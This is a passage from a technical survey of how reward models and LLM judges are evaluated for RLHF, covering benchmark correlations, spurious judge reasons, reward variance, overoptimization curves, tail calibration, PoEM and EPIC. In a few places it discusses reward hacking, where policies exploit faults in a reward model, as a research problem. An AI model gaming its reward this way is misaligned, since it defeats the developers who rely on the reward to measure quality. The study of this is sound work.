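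The researchers conclude that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage, meaning one was built from the other or both came from the same series of training steps. The requirement may be quite strict, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model and differ only in their post-training. The experiment doesn't explain why the mismatch matters, and it covers just one policy and three mismatched reward models. Still, the gap of about five points is much larger than the differences within the first group. The researchers advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

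The kind of training prompt may also matter. The two reward models trained only on Skywork pairs had good benchmark scores and the right lineage, but PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection, and the policies trained with these reward models scored one to three points below the first group.

These results make the overall correlation almost meaningless. The correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three trained on reversed preferences. The benchmark would be useful for detecting very bad reward models, but anyone choosing among the other 14 would have done better to pick the one with the lowest score.

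Two other benchmarks had the same problem. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also had the highest scores of the 17 on RewardBench and on the part of PPE based on correct answers. PPE had predicted the results of DPO fairly well in Frick and colleagues' experiment, but here its highest scores went to the reward models that did poorly with PPO.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

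Researchers can check a judge's written explanations as well as its accuracy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with two judges that had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks: Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, and RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge.

Each judge provided the reward for training Qwen3-8B with PPO. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with a reference response from another model. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its response was longer than the reference by more than a limit of 40–60%.

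The measured reward rose steadily with both judges. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on outside tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The length limit was the same in both runs, so increasingly long answers alone can't explain the collapse.

To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues examined the judges' reasons, as Wang and colleagues examined judges' critiques. They call a verdict spuriously correct if the judge picks the right response but its explanation misses the reason that response is better. In their example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic response to a clinical one, but says it is better because it has a bulleted list. The spurious correctness rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that are spuriously correct.

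| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Spurious: Qwen3-14B | Spurious: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

A judge that favors bulleted lists can do well on a benchmark where the better responses happen to have more lists. In training, the policy can add lists to any response, so they stop being a sign of quality. This would explain the collapse, although the experiment doesn't test it directly, and the two judges also differ in size and training.

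Lai and colleagues give each judge a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which it gives both the right verdict and the right reason. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gives the right verdict on 74.7% of pairs, but 59.0% of those verdicts lack the right reason, so its fidelity is 30.6%. Qwen3-14B's is 44.5%. Across several judges, fidelity correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the policies trained with those judges on the three benchmarks, while accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

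These figures exaggerate the difference because they depend heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is still the better predictor on every benchmark, but six policies are too few to establish that the advantage is real. Those six judges are all versions of Qwen3, the same family as the policy, so the kind of mismatch that hurt PPO in *RewardBench 2* might have contributed to RRM-32B's failure. However, nobody has shown that lineage matters in the same way for judges that give their verdicts in words.

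#### Can one model supply both the reasons and the check?

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also checked whether each judge's explanation matched them. A judge might get a low spurious correctness rate because its reasons resemble Gemini 3 Pro's, even if they are no better than another judge's.

Gemini 3 Pro's results on PPE support this concern. Its accuracy was 62.7%, lower than Qwen3-14B's, yet only 1.6% of its correct verdicts counted as spurious. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate, at 69.8%, but 8.3% of its correct verdicts counted as spurious. It would be strange for the less accurate judge to have the right reason for nearly all its correct verdicts unless the test favored its way of explaining things.

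But similarity to Gemini can't explain all the results. GPT-5 in thinking mode had a lower spurious rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks, despite coming from a different developer. Strong models from several developers also had much lower rates than RRM-32B.

HelpSteer3 provides the best evidence that the measure captures something real. Its human annotators wrote comments on the responses, and Gemini 3 Pro combined these into one explanation. For the other two benchmarks, Gemini was given only the voters' choice of response and had to infer a reason, which could be sensible and still differ from the voters' actual reason. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's spurious rate was 19 points higher than Qwen3-14B's, so the gap between the two judges doesn't depend on reasons that Gemini inferred.

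Lai and colleagues also had people check 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions agreed well with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of right cases that get flagged. If the score here measures how well Gemini identified matching explanations, always answering "match" would score about 0.75, since about 60% of Qwen3-14B's explanations matched. The check therefore gives some support for using Gemini as a grader, but it can't show that the reference reasons were right, because the people compared Qwen3-14B's explanations with those same references. A second set of references, written by people or a different model, would test that directly.

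#### Training judges on their reasons

Lai and colleagues also trained judges to give better reasons. Their method, R-Align, rewards a judge for a correct verdict only if its explanation also matches the reference, whereas the ordinary method rewards every correct verdict. They used an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check the explanations because Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to run throughout training.

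Ordinary training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the spurious rate from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered the spurious rate to 29.2%. Policies trained with the original judge averaged 59.1 over eight tests, compared with 59.4 for those trained with the judge after ordinary training and 61.7 after R-Align. R-Align also led to the highest policy score with an 8-billion-parameter judge, where the scores were 58.1, 57.6 and 59.7 in the same order.

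This is better evidence than the correlations because the ordinary and R-Align judges started from the same model and saw the same preference pairs. The policy tests also don't use the reference reasons. But the R-Align judges had extra information from Gemini 3 Pro's explanations, so part of the improvement may come from learning from a stronger model. The gains were also uneven. With the 14-billion-parameter judges, R-Align led by 4.5 points on WildBench, a test based on real user requests, but trailed slightly on the coding test.

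### Why the correlations disagree

The correlation a study finds between benchmark scores and outcomes depends heavily on how much its reward models vary in quality. Suppose the correlation is 0.87 across a wide range of reward models. If a developer considers only the better ones, and their scores vary a third as much, the correlation falls to about 0.51, even though the underlying relationship is the same. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, which makes a weak or even negative correlation more likely. *RewardBench 2* included very poor ones, which makes a strong correlation more likely. Most developers choose among good reward models, so the lower figures are more relevant to them.

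In both studies that compared the two optimization methods, a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicted results better for best-of-N than for PPO. In best-of-N, the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses, which is almost the same task as the benchmark. PPO also depends on how the reward model scores responses that the policy learns to write during training, and on how widely those scores are spread, which accuracy doesn't measure.

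Lineage mattered in the PPO experiment but had no visible benefit in the DPO one. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from a different model family than the Llama policy, yet it produced the third-best policy of the nine. The smaller Skywork reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B, like the policy, but the policy trained with it did no better than the untrained model. Perhaps lineage matters only when the policy generates new responses during training. But the DPO reward models also differed in size, data and training method, any of which could have hidden an effect.

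For a developer, a benchmark is therefore most useful for rejecting bad reward models. If the goal is to select responses, a reasonable next step is to test the remaining models with best-of-N on the developer's own prompts. If the goal is PPO, building a reward model from the policy's own lineage and doing a short training run makes more sense than continuing to look for a higher score. Reading a sample of a judge's explanations takes little effort, and it might have raised doubts about RRM-32B before training.

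More precise answers would require many more trained policies. A study needs about 29 independent policies to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The studies that trained policies each used 7 to 17 reward models or judges, and many of these were closely related.

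## What besides ranking accuracy decides how a reward behaves under optimization?

Pairwise accuracy tests only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, and it moves the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, which may be rare in a benchmark. This helps explain why *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to quite different policies. A developer can examine the gaps between scores and the highest-scoring responses before training.

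### Rewards that barely differ

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning with policy gradient methods such as PPO is slow when the reward hardly varies across the policy's current responses, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

A prompt's reward variance is the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward, with each response weighted by its probability under the policy. Suppose the policy has three possible answers to the train question, and two reward models both rank them in the correct order.

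| Response | Probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:15 (right) | 0.200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16:05 (wrong) | 0.799 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Garbled text | 0.001 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mean reward | | 0.199 | 0.958 |
| Reward variance | | 0.161 | 0.004 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and raising the logit makes the response more probable. The first update changes each logit in proportion to

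p × (r − r̄),

where p is the response's probability, r its reward and r̄ the mean reward. For 16:15, this is 0.2 × 0.801 = 0.160 with Model A and 0.2 × 0.042 = 0.0084 with Model B. After accounting for the changes to the other two logits, the probability of the right answer starts to rise about 22 times faster with Model A. Both models have 100% pairwise accuracy and use the same range of scores, but Model B uses most of its range to separate the two times from garbled text, which the policy almost never writes.

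The general theorem gives a minimum training time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

with the variance averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for the true reward as well as the one used in training. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also prevents the gradient from growing quickly as training proceeds. Actual training can be much slower than the minimum. In the example, Model B's variance is 38 times smaller, which raises the minimum time only 3.4-fold.

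Another theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high reward to a single good response and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. A further theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. If a reward model gives a high reward only to a response that one policy sometimes produces and another never does, the second policy cannot learn from it. This could be one reason lineage mattered in RewardBench 2's PPO experiment, but that is a guess.

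These two theorems assume the simple policy with one logit per response, and all three assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. They also prove only that such reward models exist. Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy is still desirable, because a reward that rises quickly in the wrong direction leads to reward hacking.

### Reward variance in practice

To see whether real training behaves this way, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five reward models to imitate it. The models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself, the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia, rather than from UltraFeedback. They also made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring the variance.

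| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
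| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imitations worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, policies trained on the imitations stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. Low variance therefore slows a policy's improvement, which matters most to a developer who can train only briefly.

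After one epoch, the six models' reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations depend heavily on the squeezed model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. Among the other five models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses have a correlation of 0.999 in the table, so their effects on training speed can't be separated. Accuracy on responses that didn't come from the policy can be misleading, since the model with the best UltraFeedback accuracy of the five had the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on the policy's responses.

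A second experiment trained policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No reward model was best for every policy. The reward model with the lowest score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in measured reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

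Measuring reward variance requires no human labels. A developer can draw several responses per prompt from the policy, score them and compute the variance for each prompt.

### Does normalizing the rewards solve the problem?

Scaling rewards up does not seem to fix the problem of low variance, even though multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. When Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, the trends stayed the same. They explain that a gradient estimated from samples contains noise, which scaling amplifies along with the signal. If training includes a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by 10 also has the same effect as dividing the penalty's coefficient β by 10, which lets the policy move further from its starting point.

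GRPO instead normalizes rewards by the standard deviation within each group of responses to a single prompt. Suppose a group of eight contains the right answer, 16:15, twice and the wrong answer, 16:05, six times. Model A gives these answers rewards of 1 and 0, and Model B gives them 1 and 0.95. After normalization, both models give each right answer a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Garbled text appears in fewer than 1% of such groups, so GRPO removes nearly all of Model B's disadvantage.

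The outcome is different in the rare group that includes a garbled response. If one replaces one of the wrong times, Model B gives weights of +0.43 to 16:15 and +0.36 to 16:05, so the update pushes both times up by nearly the same amount. Model A gives them +1.46 and −0.21. Normalizing over a whole batch of prompts instead of within each group would also help less, because a prompt with small gaps would still get small weights compared with prompts with large gaps.

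Normalizing rewards within a group can also amplify noise. If all eight responses are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized rewards and penalties. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) uses the term "oversensitivity" for a reward model's tendency to score equally good answers differently, and proposes grouping similar scores together. The paper used RewardBench 2's Ties items to measure how well each reward model separates good answers from bad ones and how well it avoids separating equally good ones. Grouping scores improved the average of these two measures for every model tested.

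The theorem doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which optimizes a different quantity from the average reward. Razin and colleagues' main experiment used RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They repeated the experiment with public reward models using GRPO, but this tested which reward model suits which policy and didn't isolate the effect of variance. A developer using GRPO would learn more by checking whether the reward gaps between good and bad responses are larger than those between equally good ones.

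### Overoptimization curves

Reward variance affects how quickly training starts to help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of when training starts to do harm. The researchers used models from the GPT-3 family, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the reward the gold model gave them.

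Their curves use the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how strongly they fade. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty, and each method has its own values of α and β.

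For best-of-N, the distance depends only on N. Rank all possible responses by score on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest of N random draws lands at position u with probability density Nu^(N−1), whereas a single draw has density 1 everywhere. If there are no ties, the KL divergence between the two is

log N − (N − 1)/N,

with the natural logarithm. For N = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. It is about 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

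Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. At N = 16, d is 1.35 and the gold reward is 0.90. The gold reward peaks at 1.00 when d is 2 (N is about 148), then falls to 0.66 by N = 60,000. Someone who tested only up to N = 16 would see the gold reward still rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results at N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β for both methods, so the policy could move further before the decline outweighed the gains. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

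*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods. These methods have no separate reward model, so the study used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. DPO can therefore overoptimize its preference data even without a reward model.

One remedy is to collect new preferences on the trained policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that dividing the same total distance over k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. They didn't test this formula, but the gains shrank after three rounds for most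 methods, and a little overoptimization remained after four. Retraining the reward model on the preferences from all rounds together gave the best results.

All these curves measure how far a reward model departs from the gold standard. If the gold standard scores neat headings above correct times, a policy with the same fault will appear to improve.

### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Best-of-N sampling applies some of the same pressure as training because it also favors high-scoring responses. A tester can draw and score a large pool of responses once, then calculate the results for every N up to the size of the pool. If the chosen responses get worse as N grows, the reward model already fails on text the starting policy generates.

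One way best-of-N differs from training is that it uses only the order of the scores, so it would always select the same response with Model A as with Model B. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. A best-of-N test therefore can't show that a reward is too flat for training.

Best-of-N also can't make a response more than N times as probable as it was under the starting policy, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. If the policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 responses, the exploit makes up at most 0.16% of the responses chosen with N = 16.

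Reinforcement learning and best-of-N can optimize a reward by different amounts at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same measured reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward. A developer who chooses N to match the KL divergence of a planned training run therefore can't expect best-of-N to give the same result as the training.

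Best-of-N is useful for finding reward models that fail early, but a good result is much weaker evidence that a reward model will work in PPO. RewardBench 2 showed this with reward models whose lineage differed from the policy's.

### Measuring the whole curve

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turned these curves into a single number. They fit one best-of-N curve to the measured reward and another to the true reward. The degree of overoptimization, γ, is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true reward's curve, so it is zero when the two curves match.

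The researchers measured γ for 14 reward models on MATH-500, using correctness as the true reward. Differences in γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the results of PPO training (r² > 0.7). They also accounted for much of the variation in best-of-64 results, but this is less surprising because γ comes from best-of-N selection and the best-of-64 results on MATH-500 use the same problems.

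Measuring γ takes a lot of compute because every reward model has to score 512,000 responses, 1,024 for each of 500 problems. Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 benchmark designs to find one that predicts γ with less compute. The table shows some of these designs, with results for one of the two policies.

| Right response | Wrong responses | Test | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | One pair | 0.03 |
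| Person's solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | One pair | 0.18 |
| Person's solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | One pair | 0.82 |
| Person's solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | Right response beats all three | 0.21 |
| Person's solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | Right response beats all three | 0.92 |
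| Person's solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | Right response beats all nine | 0.94 |
| Person's solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | Average over nine pairs | 0.85 |

RewardBench's mathematics section uses the first design, which predicts almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while machine-written ones with full steps averaged 407, so a reward model's bias toward longer or shorter responses could decide many comparisons. Kim and colleagues recommend making right and wrong responses similar in everything except correctness, comparing several responses per prompt, and collecting them from many models. The style variants, which follow RM-Bench, were a poor substitute for mistakes made by different models.

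They also warn against choosing a benchmark only by how well it predicts γ. One design had an r² of almost 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached more than 0.83 with PPO. The warning makes sense because γ is calculated from best-of-N results, so it misses whatever best-of-N misses. But the evidence is weak, because with only 14 reward models the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance. The study also covers only mathematics, where correctness gives a clear true reward, so its ranking of designs may not hold for open-ended chat.

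### Faults among the highest scores

A stronger search depends more and more on the reward model's highest scores. With N = 64, half of the chosen responses come from roughly the top 1% of scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call the relationship between rank and quality in this region "tail calibration". Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at position u in the ranking. The expected quality of the response that best-of-N chooses is then

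V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct, and a response's chance of being correct equals its percentile in the reward's ranking, so that a response at the 80th percentile is correct 80% of the time. If a fault then fills the top 1% with wrong responses, pairwise accuracy between right and wrong responses falls from 83% to 81%. A developer might ignore that drop, but the fault has a much larger effect on best-of-N.

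| N | Correct without the fault | Correct with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% |
| 4 | 80% | 76% |
| 16 | 94% | 79% |
| 64 | 98% | 51% |
| 256 | over 99% | 8% |

Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get worse with larger N only if Q turns down somewhere. Whether this happens can depend on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. If the errors are normally distributed and don't depend on the response's quality, a larger N keeps helping, as in the simple theory of independent noise. If very large errors are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), an extreme score is more likely to come from a large error than from a good response, and as N grows, the chosen responses eventually become no better than random ones. Even normally distributed errors can make the result worse than random selection if they are largest for bad responses.

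Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their gold reward to the policy moving away from the text the reward model was trained on.

Real failures of this kind were rare in Gui and colleagues' main test, which used the public responses from PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks, or 65 combinations. In six of these, all in Python programming, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than the average response. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest when the model chose between two responses (N = 2) and had fallen by 5.9 points at N = 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy even at N = 2, and their losses by N = 32 ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points.

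The researchers then used half of the data to decide when to limit N and the other half to check whether the limit helped. Quality in the top eighth predicted where it would help with an AUROC of 0.983, but ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well at 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. On this evidence, a tail test isn't clearly better than accuracy at identifying bad reward models, but it also shows which values of N are risky. In the six bad combinations, the limits raised accuracy by about 9 points over always using N = 32.

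Only 32 responses per prompt were available, so the top eighth contained four. An average over those four can hide a fault confined to the top 1%. A fault confined to the top 0.1% would affect only about 3% of the responses chosen with N = 32, and no pool of responses can rule out faults that appear only at larger N. The test also needs the correct label for each response, so it is easiest to use where a program can check the answer.

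### Predicting a policy from other policies

None of these measurements shows what a trained policy would write. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, try to predict this by combining policies that someone has already trained on other rewards. Their method uses a known formula for the policy that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β).

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and the symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, the exponentials multiply. The new policy is therefore

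π_new(y) ∝ π₀(y) × (π₁(y)/π₀(y))^α₁ × (π₂(y)/π₀(y))^α₂ × …,

where π₁, π₂ and the rest are the policies trained on the old rewards, which the researchers call experts.

Suppose the starting policy gives two responses equal probability. One expert prefers the first response by 4 to 1, and another prefers the second by 9 to 1. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the combined odds for the first response are 4 × (1/9)^0.5, or 4 to 3, so its probability is 57%. For a language model, PoEM makes this calculation one token at a time, which is an approximation because rescaling the probabilities at every token isn't the same as rescaling them once over all complete responses.

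To find the weights for a new reward, PoEM scores a small set of sample responses and subtracts each prompt's average score. It then uses regression to predict these scores from the logarithms of the ratios in the formula. The coverage score measures how well the prediction works on samples that the regression hasn't used:

coverage = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared centered scores).

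A coverage of 0.7 means the experts account for 70% of the variation in the new reward. If coverage is low, the developer should ignore the prediction or train another expert.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested PoEM by training a policy on each new reward and comparing it with PoEM's prediction. The next table covers rewards made by combining old ones. Relative KL is the prediction's divergence from the trained policy divided by the starting policy's divergence from the trained policy, so a value below 1 means the prediction is closer to the trained policy than the starting policy is.

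| Experts | Combined rewards | Median relative KL | Prediction closer than starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on rewards computed by programs | 32 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| DPO on rewards computed by programs | 32 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| PPO on four leading reward models | 8 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| PPO on helpfulness and harmlessness rewards | 3 | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

On the program-based rewards, the predictions typically recovered 83–100% of the gain from training. In the DPO row, PoEM often got a similar reward to the trained policy but produced different text, so the gain alone isn't enough to judge a prediction. These results required adjusting how strongly PoEM applied the experts' changes, because the GRPO and DPO training had discarded the scale of the reward.

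A separate test combined a reward for correct mathematics with one for response length. PoEM came within 1.3 points of the trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length, while the best single expert could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens.

Results were harder to predict for rewards that aren't combinations of old ones. The researchers left out each expert in turn and predicted it from the others. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was. Three of the 23 predictions with higher coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with lower coverage. But the cutoff for "higher" differed between sets of experts, and in a further set the predictions recovered more than half of the gain even though coverage was near zero, so a developer can't rely on a single threshold.

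PoEM could save the most compute when the reward itself takes a lot of compute. In one test, five experts trained on smaller Skywork reward models predicted the result of training on the 8-billion-parameter version. Their prediction was closer to the trained policy than a second training run on the large reward model was. PoEM ran the large reward model only on the sample responses, whereas training runs it on every response the policy writes.

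The language-model experiments used very small policies, mostly Qwen3-0.6B, with Qwen3-1.7B for tool use. Nobody knows yet whether PoEM works for large models or long training runs. It also needs several experts trained from the same starting policy, so it saves work only after a developer has trained them. Its predictions are least reliable for rare exploits. If the new reward has a flaw that appears in neither the sample responses nor the experts' behavior, coverage can be high even though real training leads to a policthat PoEM didn't predict.

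## Can the distance between two reward functions guarantee a good policy?

The measurements so far only estimate how a policy will turn out. Researchers in games and robotics have looked for a stronger test, a distance between the learned and true rewards that limits regret without training a policy. If the distance is small enough, the policy that is best under the learned reward can lose only a little true reward. Such guarantees exist, but they depend heavily on where the tester compares the two rewards.

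### Why subtraction misleads

These methods treat a task as a series of steps. At each step the policy is in a state s, takes an action a and reaches a next state s′, and the reward function gives this transition a number, R(s, a, s′). A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards.

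Suppose a robot is either on its charging dock or off it, and chooses at each step where to be next. The true reward is 1 for a step that ends on the dock and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Transition | True reward | Shaped copy | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away → away | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Away → dock | 1 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Dock → away | 0 | −10 | 0.6 |
| Dock → dock | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

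Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't reliably show whether they lead to similar policies. The root-mean-square difference from the true reward is 6.7 for the shaped copy, which has the same best policy as the true reward, but only 0.6 for the reversed reward, which keeps the robot off the dock forever. Rescaling can also make the difference misleading. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward multiplied by a tiny number is almost identical to its own negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders.

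The shaped copy adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every true reward, where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state, here 10 for the dock and 0 for away. Designers use this method, called potential shaping, to give a policy earlier hints about where to go. The robot can't exploit the bonus, because it loses the bonus when it leaves the dock. If it enters and leaves at once, it earns 10 and then loses 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of 1, the same as the true reward gives for those two steps. Over an endless run, all the added terms cancel except −Φ for the starting state, which doesn't depend on the policy.

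Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best. As Gleave and colleagues restate the result, adding any other term changes the best policies for some reward and some environment. A useful distance therefore has to stay the same when a reward is changed by potential shaping or multiplied by a positive number, but reflect any other difference that would matter if the environment changed.

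### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), does this in two steps. The first puts each reward into a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·E[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γ·E[R(S, A, S′)].

E means an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently from distributions the tester chooses. The second term is the average reward for leaving s′, the third is the average reward for leaving s, and the last is the average reward over S, A and S′. A high potential at s lowers every reward for leaving s, so subtracting their average cancels it. The potential at s′ cancels in the same way.

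In the robot example, with both states equally likely, the true reward averages 0.5 from either state. The canonical value of away → dock is

1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The shaped copy averages 5 from away, −5 from the dock and 0 overall, so the same transition gets

10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5.

The two rewards also have the same canonical values on the other transitions, +0.5 for steps that end on the dock and −0.5 for steps that end away from it. The reversed reward has −0.1 and +0.1, respectively.

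The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The shaped copy has a correlation of 1 with the true reward and a distance of 0. Multiplying the copy by 100 would leave the distance at 0. The reversed reward has a correlation of −1 and the maximum distance of 1. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71.

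Gleave and colleagues then prove that a policy that is best under the learned reward has a regret of at most

16·K·‖R‖·D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well that distribution covers what the policies do. Neither of the two best policies may make any transition more than K times as probable as the coverage distribution does. In the robot example, a robot that stays on the dock always makes the same transition, which has a probability of 0.25 under even coverage of the four transitions, so K is 4. The bound is then about 450 times D. The robot can never lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.022. That requires a correlation above 0.999, which is a very demanding standard for a world with two states.

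In practice, much larger distances still distinguished good rewards from bad ones. Gleave and colleagues trained policies on several rewards in a maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal, then did the same in a second maze with the wall moved. Two of the learned rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations while training a policy. Returns closer to zero are better.

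| Reward | EPIC, random transitions | EPIC, expert transitions | EPIC, mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
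| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

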